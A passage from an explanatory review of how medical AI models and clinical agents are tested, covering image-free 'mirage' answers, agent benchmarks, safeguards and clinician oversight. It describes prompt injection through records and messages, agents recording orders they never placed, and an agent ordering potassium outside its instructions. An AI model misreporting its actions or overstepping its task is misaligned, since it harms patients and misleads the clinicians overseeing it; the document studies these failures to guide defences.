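| Image swapped, 40 NEJM questions | 83.3 → 51.7 | 80.8 → 47.5 | 36.7 → 41.7 |

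GPT-5 lost less than four points on the *JAMA* questions without the images, so a high score there is poor evidence that a model can read images. The 175 questions in the third row are a stricter test because clinicians agreed that they require the image. Random guessing would score 20% on them, yet GPT-5 scored almost twice that without the image. GPT-4o scored far below chance because it often refused to answer, as a clinician would want, and the scoring counts refusals as mistakes.

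The answer options seem to explain much of GPT-5's success. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, which is chance for five options. With the image, the same change raised its score to 90.9%. GPT-5 had probably used the original set of options as a clue, or remembered the published question. Neither would help with a real patient, because there are no answer options to choose from.

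For the swap test, Gu and colleagues replaced the original image with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option the right answer. They attribute the drop in scores to reliance on learned pairings between images and answers. That may be too harsh, because if GPT-5 had ignored the images completely, it would have repeated its old answers and scored at most 17%. The new images must therefore have changed many of its answers. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

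They conclude that medical benchmark scores don't directly reflect readiness for real care, and they want developers to report stress test results alongside accuracy. They also found that newer models did only modestly better under stress.

### Descriptions of images that never arrived

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray, but attached no images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call these descriptions mirages. With extra instructions of the kind evaluators often use, most models produced them 90% to 100% of the time.

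The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that didn't exist, 200 times for each of five image types. Many of its answers were "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but overall more of them named a disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photo of a mole failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis. In an agent, a file lost between two steps could lead to a referral or an order before anyone noticed.

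Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual scores on six image and video benchmarks, three of them medical, when researchers withheld the visual material. These percentages overstate how well the models do without it, because the calculation doesn't subtract lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 68% on it with the images would keep 74% of that score by guessing at random.

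In another experiment, the researchers trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers, but not the images, from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On questions held back from training, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could only have used patterns in the wording, so a high score on that benchmark doesn't show that a model can read X-rays.

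Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning benchmarks by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, this left 514 of 2,000 questions, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 65.5% to 41.1%. But three models guessing at random among five options would eliminate about half of the questions, so the number removed is higher than the number that can be worked out from the text alone. The researchers accept that the cleaned scores are comparable only among the models used for the cleaning. They conclude that high benchmark accuracy doesn't reliably indicate visual understanding, but they explicitly don't claim that models never use images.

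Newer models can still answer many questions about images without seeing them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions, not all of them medical. For 46% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image, though this figure includes lucky guesses.

### How much the image matters

Giving a model another patient's image tests more directly whether the image affects its answers. *PSF-Med* (2026) describes this method for medical models and also reports that MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, gave the same answer with and without the image 84% to 89% of the time.

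The project's August data release, PSF-Med (2026), reports how often GPT-5 mini changed its answer when asked the same question again, which gives a baseline for judging whether the image matters. On about 500 hard yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, the model changed 7.5% of its answers on a repeat and 41.6% when given another patient's X-ray, so the image clearly affected its answers. Even with the right X-ray, it was correct only 68% of the time, while always answering "yes" would have scored 59%. The project chose these questions for their difficulty, so the figures don't describe the model's performance on ordinary X-rays.

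Smaller models also use images to some extent. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports that five small open models lost between 7 and 20 percentage points without the images. Models therefore appear to combine evidence from the image with guesses from the text, in proportions that vary with the model and the question.

Users can't easily tell whether a model used the image to produce a particular answer. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions models wrote with an image and without one. A doctor also learns little by asking the model "are you sure?" *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested such challenges with 60 questions from an Italian state medical exam, using either the real image or a blank one. Vague expressions of doubt overturned 62.5% of answers based on real images and 51.8% of those based on blanks. A false claim that others agreed on a different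 answer overturned nearly all answers in both groups.

### Comparisons with radiologists

The best-known comparison of radiologists and AI models on difficult scans is *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. Board-certified radiologists correctly diagnosed 83% of its 50 cases, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best model tested, 30%. Two months later, the lab reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) that Gemini 3 Pro had reached 51%.

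The lab has since released RadLE 2.0, which tests 16 models on 200 cases. Each reader gives a diagnosis and a confidence rating, or answers "I don't know". A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum score is 2,000 points. A reader who was fully confident every time and right in 120 cases would score 400. Answering "I don't know" in half of the 80 cases they got wrong would have raised their score to 800.

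Radiologists scored 988.7 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Gemini 3 Pro almost matched the radiologists on accuracy alone, so the remaining gap is mostly in recognizing when an answer may be wrong. A system needs that ability to work autonomously with only occasional checks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at deciding when to hand a case to a human.

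The lab has announced a full paper on these results, but so far the details come from charts and press coverage. The radiologists earned only about half of the available points, which suggests that the cases are much harder than a normal day's work. The scores therefore can't predict how often either group would misread a routine chest X-ray.

Models built for radiology may do better than general ones, but the evidence is mixed. Harrison.ai, an imaging company, reports in *Domain beats generalist where it counts* that its research model scored 86.5 on an exam with a pass mark of 73.2, while GPT-5.4 scored 44. Axis Imaging News quotes a company doctor claiming that the model can pass an exam that qualifies radiologists to practise, but the company's article describes internal mock exams "inspired by" the British one, which is weaker evidence. In RadLE 2.0, by contrast, the specialised medical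 models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong. The Harrison.ai result would be more convincing if an independent group repeated it.

### Images within a conversation

A patient may also send a photo during a consultation, so the system has to ask for the right picture, interpret it and connect it with what the patient has described. Google tested this with a multimodal version of AMIE. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), Saab and colleagues wrote 105 scenarios that included skin photos, heart tracings and clinical documents. As in the text-only study covered in the previous section, actors took each case to both AMIE and primary care physicians.

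Specialists rated AMIE above generalists on 7 of 9 measures of how it handled this material and on 29 of 32 other measures, including diagnostic accuracy. This is encouraging because the system had to use the material in conversation, with no answer options to exploit. But every scenario came with a suitable file, whereas a patient at home might send a blurred photo or one of the wrong mole. Comparing AMIE with generalists also doesn't show that it reads a heart tracing as well as a cardiologist.

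### What each added data type does to testing

A system for assessing breathless patients might use clinical notes, a chest X-ray, blood tests and a heart tracing, but many patients will lack at least one of these when it runs. The model may fail to detect that something is missing. *Seeing without Looking* (2026), which wasn't specifically about medicine, added an "unknown" option to questions about images. Two of the five models tested chose it about 80% of the time when heavy noise obscured the image, but none of the five chose it when there was no image at all.

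Ordinary software can catch a missing file before the model runs, without relying on the model's judgement. Asadi and colleagues also describe a companion study of a heart-imaging system that compared its answers with and without the image, which eliminated mirages while maintaining diagnostic accuracy. Some agents, including one for oncology, send images to specialised programs instead of relying on the language model's own reading, but someone still has to confirm that the program received the right scan.

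Conflicting data may be more dangerous, since nothing is obviously missing. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) altered the text so that it conflicted with the image. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 17%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the models must often have followed the misleading text. Models with medical training weren't consistently better. A mistaken diagnosis can be copied from note to note for years, and a scan may be the best chance to catch it. A system that relies on the note rather than the scan would repeat the mistake and appear to confirm it.

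Zhu and colleagues also list changes across sites and scanners among the conditions that accuracy scores don't reveal. A model can exploit such differences. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues showed that a network trained to detect pneumonia could also recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than another, so the source of the X-ray was a useful clue to the diagnosis. A model that relies on this kind of shortcut scores higher at familiar hospitals but fails at a new one. Extra data types create more opportunities for shortcuts. For example, doctors order some blood tests mainly when they already suspect a serious disease, so the existence of a test can be a clue.

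Performance can also differ between groups of patients, sometimes because the measurements themselves are less accurate for one group. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, miss low oxygen more often in patients with dark skin. Missing data can make these differences worse. People with poor access to care tend to have shorter records and fewer old scans, so the system may have the least information about the same patients who are worst represented in its training data. Average accuracy won't show these differences. If a system is right for 90% of 9,000 patients in one group and 70% of 1,000 in another, its overall accuracy is still 88%.

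To check all of this for the breathlessness system, the hospital would have to consider every combination of available data, site and patient group. Four data types, each present or absent, give 15 possibilities, excluding the one in which all the data are missing. Across five sites and four patient groups, that makes 15 × 5 × 4 = 300 combinations. Adding a fifth data type would more than double this to 620.

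Showing that the severe error rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a severe error, by the previous section's calculation for conversations. That is manageable for the system as a whole, but showing it separately for each of the 300 cells would take 90,000 cases. A system with a true severe error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have only about a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases in a given cell without a severe error, so most cells would fail the test even though the system met the standard.

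Some cells would also fill very slowly. If 2% of patients have a particular combination of data, 10% attend a particular site and 5% belong to a particular group, one patient in 10,000 meets all three conditions, assuming they are unrelated. Finding 300 such patients would mean screening about three million. The MASAI trial needed more than 100,000 women to evaluate one type of image for one task.

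It would be unreasonable to demand a full study of every cell. Statisticians can pool information from similar cells, but this assumes the system behaves similarly in them, which is uncertain for models that change their answers after irrelevant edits. A better option is to narrow the permitted use. If the system runs only with both notes and an X-ray, and the other two data types remain optional, the number of cells falls from 300 to 80. The hospital could also test the most likely and most dangerous cells first, such as a missing heart tracing in a patient with chest pain.

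### Why the extra data are still worth having

The same experiments show why developers want multimodal systems. On the NEJM questions that require an image, adding the image raised GPT-5's score from 37.7% to 66.3%. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, adding accurate text to the image raised GPT-5's score from 67% to 83%.

For example, a young man with a history of asthma writes that he is suddenly short of breath. A system that receives only text might reasonably suggest his inhaler. If he is in an emergency department and his X-ray shows a collapsed lung, a multimodal system can correct that suggestion. To do so, it must give the X-ray more weight than the plausible story in the text, and in the conflict tests, systems did not do this reliably.

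*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese licensing exams, measures the balance between these effects by giving models each question with and without its images. It counts the answers that are right only with the images and subtracts those that are right only without them. Suppose that images correct 20 answers in 100 and make 8 others wrong. The net gain is 12, but a hospital should also want to know which patients errors like those 8 would affect.

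There is much less evidence from patient care. No prospective study appears to have shown that patients do better when a general multimodal model receives images or signals as well as text. Fan and colleagues found that studies of medical agents test performance in new settings less consistently than they test accuracy on the task itself. Baydili and colleagues call for prospective studies at independent sites that enrol representative patients consecutively. A hospital could begin with a shadow deployment, which runs the system on live cases but hides its output from the staff giving care. It could run text-only, image-only and combined versions on the same patients and compare each version's output with the final diagnosis. If the combined version did best, a randomised trial could test whether clinicians who receive its output make better decisions than those who receive the text-only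 version's output.

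## What can go wrong when a system carries out many steps

If a system only drafts X-ray reports, a radiologist can correct a misreading before anyone relies on it. An agent that makes the same mistake may then order a drug, cancel a test and message the patient, and each step can look reasonable given the one before. An agent's safety therefore depends on how often it makes mistakes and how soon they are caught.

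### How errors build up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds at the next. The chance of completing n steps without an error is then pⁿ. With p = 0.98 and n = 20, that is about 67%, so about one run in three contains at least one error.

Checking for errors makes a successful run much more likely. If a check after every step catches a share c of the errors, and the agent repairs each one caught, the chance of finishing without an uncorrected error is (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ. With c = 0.8, errors remain in only 0.4% of steps, and the chance for 20 steps rises from 67% to 92%. A single check at the end that catches and repairs 80% of the faulty runs does about as well, at 93%. But by then the patient may have taken the wrong tablet, and the agent has to undo every later step that relied on the mistake.

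Checks also raise false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, it will interrupt a run of 20 correct steps about once on average. A clinician then loses time, or the agent changes something that was right.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but they often aren't. An agent that uses a child's weight from the wrong year will get every weight-based dose wrong. The check can also fail for the same reason as the agent. Suppose half of the errors come from a faulty summary that the checking software also reads. The software catches none of those errors and 80% of the rest, so c falls to 0.4 and the share of clean runs falls to 79%.

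Errors can also cluster in certain patients. An agent might make no errors with nine patients in ten but get 20% of steps wrong with the tenth, whose record is long and complicated. Its average accuracy per step would still be 98%. About 90% of runs would be free of errors, compared with 67% if errors were spread evenly, but almost every patient with a complicated record would be exposed to an error, and those are probably the sickest patients.

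### Tests in medical record systems

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) was the first widely used test of agents in medical records. It uses a simulated record system containing the de-identified data of 100 Stanford patients. Two internists wrote its 300 tasks, half of which involve looking up information and half changing the record. In one task, the agent finds a patient's last HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and orders a new test if the result is more than a year old.

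The best of the 12 models in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 70% of the tasks, including 85% of the look-ups and 54% of the changes. It completed every one-step task, 82% of two-step tasks and 23% of longer ones. Independent errors alone wouldn't produce such a steep fall, because a rate of 82% over two steps implies about 90% per step, which would give 74% over three.

Chen, Postelnik and colleagues found in *MedAgentBench v2* that some of the longer tasks were ambiguous. The HbA1c task, for example, didn't specify what to do if the patient had never had the test. They also gave GPT-4.1 a calculator, ready-made forms for searches and orders, and instructions in its prompt to plan before acting. This agent completed 91% of the original tasks.

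Adding notes on past failures raised the score to 98%, but those notes came from the same kinds of task and drew on the expected answers. The agent scored 89% on 300 new tasks, which better indicates how it would handle unfamiliar work and is below the 95% that Chen and colleagues consider necessary for patient safety. Even 95% would mean 50 failures in 1,000 tasks, which might be tolerable for finding vaccination dates but not for prescribing opioids.

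Longer tasks remain much harder. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues at Stanford turned 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists into tasks that take 27 tool calls on average. The agent must search the record, interpret what it finds, place orders and write a note. The researchers ran each model three times on every task.

| Model | Success in a single attempt | At least one success in three attempts | Success in all three |
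|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 37.7% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 27.9% | 6.0% |

The errors in these results aren't independent. If every task were equally hard for GPT-5.5, it would succeed at least once in three attempts on 85% of tasks and all three times on 10%. The actual figures are much closer together, so it can do some tasks fairly reliably and repeatedly fails others. Retrying therefore helps less than the single-attempt score suggests. Retrying is also easier in a benchmark, where each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the record. A failed attempt on a real patient may leave some of its orders in place, and a second attempt could then order the same drug again.

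GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 even though it took more steps, averaging 42 tool calls per task compared with 25. Liu and colleagues think it gained from searching the record more thoroughly. Extra steps can lower the risk of error if the agent uses them to look things up or check its work.

The researchers divided each task into about seven checkpoints, and an agent had to pass all of them to complete the task. If checkpoints were independent, an agent that passed 89% of them would complete only 46% of tasks, which was GPT-5.5's score. That score doesn't mean GPT-5.5 would harm the other 54% of patients. Both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion, and more often left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a warning. Like the omissions in the harm benchmark described earlier, these matter most when no doctor reviews the plan.

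Models released since the spring of 2026, which PhysicianBench's published results don't include, also leave work undone. In *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents question a simulated patient, order tests and record a diagnosis. Clinicians specified in advance which questions and actions each of the 333 cases required. Claude Opus 5 got the diagnosis right in 90.7% of cases but met every requirement in only 29.4%, the best result among 31 models. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 87.4% and 24.3%.

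The agents asked most of the required questions but often skipped required actions. Claude Opus 5 completed all the required actions in 44% of cases. Running out of steps explains little of this. Removing the overall step limit on a sample of 50 cases let Astra meet all the requirements in four more cases and Opus 5 in two more. Some doctors might reasonably skip a test once the diagnosis seems clear, so the strict score probably understates how well the models did. Even so, a correct diagnosis is poor evidence that an agent completed the required steps.

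Agents get similar results on long tasks with many rules. *χ-Bench* (2026) tested 30 combinations of models and agent software on health care workflows, and the best combination resolved 28% of the tasks. These percentages don't measure how often agents would make errors in a hospital, since the researchers chose the tasks and scored them strictly. But they make it hard to argue that today's agents could take over long clinical tasks without checks.

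### An oncology agent with and without its tools

The benefits of tools can far outweigh the drawbacks of the extra steps they require. In *Nature Cancer* in 2025, Dyke Ferber and colleagues described an agent that used GPT-4 to plan cancer care. It could call programs that predict genetic changes from tissue slides, measure tumours on scans, and search medical literature and a database of cancer genes. The researchers tested it on 20 realistic patient cases that combined text and images.

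The agent used the appropriate tools 87.5% of the time and reached correct conclusions in 91% of cases, but cited the relevant guidelines only 75.5% of the time. On the researchers' main comparison, it scored 87.2%, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 without the tools.

Much of that gap comes from access to information. Without the tools, GPT-4 couldn't measure whether a tumour had grown, however well it reasoned about treatment. The result is good evidence for giving a model specialised tools, but weaker evidence that an agent notices when one of them is wrong. The study also covered only 20 cases, far too few to measure rare harm, and its agent only gave advice, so it didn't test what happens when an agent places orders.

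### How agents fail

An agent can use the wrong patient's data or outdated data. The diabetes agent from the first section would have raised the metformin dose if it had relied on the patient's old kidney test. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) separately scores whether an agent found the necessary evidence and whether that evidence belonged to the right patient. Separate scores are useful because an agent can read a result correctly but apply it to the wrong patient.

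A tool error can look like a medical finding. Suppose an agent searches for a patient's allergies, the connection fails and the software returns an empty list. If the agent records "no known allergies", the system might later prescribe penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. Developers can prevent much of this by making failed searches return an error instead of an empty list.

Some orders can't be undone once staff have carried them out. A long-acting antipsychotic injection, for example, stays in the body for weeks. If the agent overlooked a note that the patient had reacted badly to the tablet form, a doctor who notices the next day can treat the side effects but can't remove the drug. An agent should therefore finish all the relevant checks before placing an order like this, including any that could safely wait until afterwards if the order were for a blood test.

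Agents can also stop too early. Chen and colleagues asked their agent to cancel a patient's orders for drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. It cancelled one order for ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, but missed a second that appeared only as free text. The agent treated the task as complete, but the patient would have kept receiving the drug.

The same agent sometimes acted outside its task. It was told to order replacement potassium if a patient's level was low, and to pair that order with a blood test the next morning, but it ordered the test even when the level was normal. The wording was ambiguous, and an unnecessary blood test does little harm. But Chen and colleagues also describe earlier attempts in which the agent ordered the potassium itself regardless of the level, and too much potassium can cause a fatal heart rhythm.

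The hardest failure for a busy doctor to spot may be an agent claiming an action it never took. In PhysicianBench, the most common problem with actions was that the agent wrote the correct one in its note but never placed the order. One example task on the project's website requires a cardiology referral for a patient with unstable blood pressure. If the agent only mentions the referral in its plan, the next doctor may assume an appointment is being arranged. Software can catch this by comparing the note with the orders in the system.

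When several agents work together, they can repeat one another's errors. Suppose one agent summarises a record and leaves out a blood thinner. A second agent plans surgery from the summary, and a third checks the plan against the same summary. All three agree that the patient can have the operation, but only the first has read the record. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, warn that such agreement can encourage clinicians to defer to the system, and that the error can be hard to trace afterwards. The checking agent would be much more useful if it read the original medication list.

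### Text that an agent takes as an instruction

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one sequence of text. It can therefore mistake a sentence in a referral letter, a patient's message or a web page for an instruction. Security specialists call deliberately exploiting this weakness prompt injection. The same mistake can happen by accident. For example, an agent could read "increase insulin by four units" in a note from last year and treat it as a current order, when a doctor had written it for a nurse on a single occasion.

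A chatbot misled in this way may give bad advice. An agent with access to a medical record could also reveal private information, change an order or send a false message in the clinic's name. The risk increases with the number of sources the agent reads and actions it can take. In a system of several agents, one agent's mistaken output can also become another's instruction.

Developers can tell the model to ignore instructions in records and messages, but this is weak protection on its own because the model may not comply consistently. A stronger defence is to enforce limits outside the model, using ordinary software to check every proposed action against a list of what the agent may do for this patient and task, whatever text the model has read. Developers can also separate the component that reads outside material from the one that places orders, and require a person's approval for sensitive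 actions.

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) proposes several controls of this kind for hospitals, including a register of agents with a named owner for each, limits on the patient data an agent can see, and automatic shut-off triggers. It estimates that the full framework would reduce incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance. This estimate comes from a simulation of invented hospitals in which the researchers assumed how often incidents occur and how often controls detect them, so it can't show whether the controls would stop an attack on a real hospital.

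### Safeguards and what they cost

Tang and Wang ran the broadest test of technical safeguards so far. They gave eight agents software that helps them find evidence and recover from failures, tracks their progress, confirms that actions have taken effect and controls permissions. They compared each agent with and without this software on three sets of tasks. Success rates were higher with the software in 19 of the 24 comparisons.

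This result is encouraging, particularly since the models stayed the same. But the researchers tested the safeguards as a package, so a hospital can't tell from the overall result which ones are worth paying for. One of the three task sets covers administrative work, such as insurance approvals. Pass@3, the success measure, normally counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, but a patient usually needs the first attempt to be right.

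Running a model several times and keeping the most common steps helped in the earlier study of misleading clinician input, but it multiplies the computation needed and doesn't correct an error that all the runs share. It also works only while the agent is planning, because an action such as giving a patient a drug can't be undone and repeated.

Other safeguards have less evidence behind them. Xie and colleagues reviewed 21 articles on systems with several agents and collected proposed measures such as approval for critical actions, reversibility and secure logs. Most of these proposals are sensible, but each has drawbacks.

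Least access means giving an agent only the records and tools it needs for a task, and removing that access afterwards. Prakash and colleagues worry about permissions that outlast their purpose, as when an agent from a finished pilot can still open patient records. Tight limits reduce the harm from both mistakes and attacks, but they can also hide information the agent needs. If a blood pressure agent can't see the psychiatric clinic's prescriptions, it may miss that a patient takes lithium and choose a drug that can raise lithium to toxic levels. It would be better to let the agent see the full list of medicines but not the psychiatric notes.

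Having a doctor approve an agent's actions before it carries them out takes time. If an agent manages 60 patients a day and places three orders for each, a doctor who spends 30 seconds on every order needs an hour and a half. If the doctor reviews only the orders that are dangerous or hard to undo, and those are one in ten, the work takes nine minutes, but someone has to decide which orders those are. Approval protects patients from an agent's error only if the doctor notices it, which is far from certain.

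A clinic can make more actions reversible by having the agent save them as drafts. A message to a patient might wait an hour before it goes out, and a prescription might stay inactive until a clinician signs it. Chen and colleagues recommend this approach for starting and stopping drugs. The delay matters little for a cholesterol tablet but a great deal for antibiotics in sepsis. A patient can also miss treatment if nobody signs the draft, so the system needs to alert someone when a draft has waited too long.

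After a mistake, logs help people find out how it happened and which other patients it affected. They should record the actual searches, results and orders, because the agent's own account may include an order it never placed. If a system has several agents, the log also has to show which agent passed on which information, or investigators may see the final error without finding its source. But detailed logs take up storage, contain sensitive patient data and need staff to review them.

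Limits on scope are easy to build and test, but a limit on each action isn't enough for an agent that acts repeatedly. For example, one rule stops the diabetes agent from raising insulin by more than two units at a time. If the agent reviews the patient every three days, it could make ten permitted increases in a month and add 20 units. The rule should also cap the total change over a set period and require a doctor's approval to exceed that cap. Stricter limits will send more patients to the doctor, including some whose treatment the agent would have handled correctly.

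Escalation is the final safeguard when an agent reaches a case it can't handle, so developers should test it directly. Xu and colleagues describe an agent for medical records that estimates its own confidence and declines to answer when it is unsure. This helps only if the estimate is reliable, and AMIE's was not. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) scores whether an agent's final decision to refer a patient or manage the case itself matches the clinician-approved decision. On a test like this, an agent that keeps a patient it should have referred gets no credit for a good explanation.

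How readily an agent should escalate cases to a doctor depends partly on how many unnecessary referrals the clinic will accept. Suppose 50 patients in 1,000 need a doctor, and the agent refers 90% of them along with 10% of everyone else. Doctors then see 140 patients instead of 1,000, but the agent misses five who needed a doctor. Referring more patients would reduce the misses but leave doctors less time for each case. Whether five misses are acceptable depends on whether those patients have a mild rash or early heart failure.

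A clinic can test much of this before the agent treats anyone. Tang and Wang introduced single faults to check whether their scoring system detected them. A clinic could test the agent the same way in a copy of its record system, by making the allergy search fail, removing a recent kidney test or adding a second patient with the same name. It could then count how often the agent stops to ask for help, and how many orders it places before doing so.

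## Whether clinicians can supervise these systems

Many plans for clinical AI rely on a doctor to catch its mistakes, but in tests, clinicians have often accepted wrong output, even after training in how such systems fail. How much this matters depends partly on what the clinic asks the doctor to check, and when.

### Four forms of oversight

The strictest arrangement is for a clinician to approve every action before it takes effect. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of K Health, a virtual clinic where a chatbot interviews the patient but a physician must review the case before any prescription goes out. The reviewer must judge each case afresh, many times a day, without drifting into routine agreement. This is harder with an agent than with a risk score, because agents start sequences of actions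 that can take hours, as Dinc and Ardic point out. A doctor approving a later step may need to know what happened in earlier ones.

A clinician can also review a system's actions soon after they happen. At the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply from its chat agent, Mo, within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over the conversation. Reviewing actions afterwards takes as much judgement as approving them in advance, and the reviewer must also be able to reverse a mistake in time.

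Reviewing a sample of actions takes much less time than reviewing every one. The reviewer mainly looks for patterns, such as an agent repeatedly overlooking kidney disease. Sampling mostly protects future patients, because it misses most individual errors. If 1,000 actions include ten errors, a 5% sample will contain half an error on average. Utah's prescription programme plans to move from prior approval to review afterwards, and then to sampling.

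Finally, a clinician can handle only the cases the system refers. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. The person on call has to understand an unfamiliar case quickly, and may get little practice with ordinary ones. The system also has to identify which cases to refer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding the software's answer when its confidence was low reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, where the reader misses a disease.

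All of these arrangements create work for clinicians. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany, who expected agents to relieve them of routine administration but also to give them more monitoring, checking and handling of exceptions.

### The arithmetic of review

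The number of errors that pass review equals the number of actions, times the error rate, times the share of errors that reviewers miss. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day with an error rate of 1%, and reviewers miss 40% of the errors, then 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 4 errors reach patients each day, or almost 1,500 a year. Many will do no harm, so the number of harmful errors will be lower.

The table compares this case with three others. The catch rates are invented, but the direction of the changes is realistic.

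| Situation | Errors in 1,000 actions | Share missed | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute per review | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| 20 seconds per review | 10 | 70% | 7 |
| Better system with less visible errors, one minute | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Better system with less visible errors, 20 seconds | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |

At one minute each, 1,000 reviews take almost 17 hours, or a full working day for about two doctors. At 20 seconds each, they take about five and a half hours, so the clinic saves more than 11 hours but misses three more errors each day.

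The third row is the most worrying, because the system makes half as many errors but patients are no safer. Developers will probably fix the obvious errors first, such as a tenfold overdose, which are also the ones a tired doctor would notice. The remaining errors will look more like good decisions. Reviewers may also stop looking carefully when 199 out of 200 actions are fine.

### How often clinicians accept wrong output

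In 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

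*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians offered error-free recommendations by a language model scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. Using the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted it.

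The effect of wrong advice on physicians was probably larger than 14 points, because that figure averages all six cases, including three in which both groups received sound recommendations. If those recommendations helped both groups equally, the gap on the other three cases was about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice that only one group received. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that also measured their accuracy without advice. Correct advice helped a great deal, and wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline.

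Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of ratings were correct at every level of experience. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were correct 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. If reviewers caught errors at those rates, they would miss between five and eight of the ten daily errors in the earlier example, so a catch rate of 60% may be optimistic.

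These rates don't transfer directly to a clinic. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, meant to build trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. No hospital would knowingly keep a product that was wrong so often. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in only a quarter of cases. Those clinicians caught errors much more often than the radiologists did, but some patients still received drugs they didn't need.

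When software is usually right, the benefits of following it can outweigh its occasional errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings. The model was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). In 477 readings (9.1%), a pathologist who had been wrong without the model was right with it. Even if all 120 errors had misled a pathologist who would otherwise have been right, they would have cancelled only about a quarter of that gain.

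Showing clinicians the software's reasoning has had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't prevent it. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones from every system, but made significantly fewer of these mistakes with an agent whose use of tools they could follow. A doctor can check a record of what the agent looked up, whereas a fluent explanation may only make the answer more persuasive.

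### Whether routine use erodes skill

Supervision also depends on clinicians keeping the skill to recognise a mistake. The study that raised the most concern about losing this skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible polyps during colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the software. They compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the software's introduction and the three months after.

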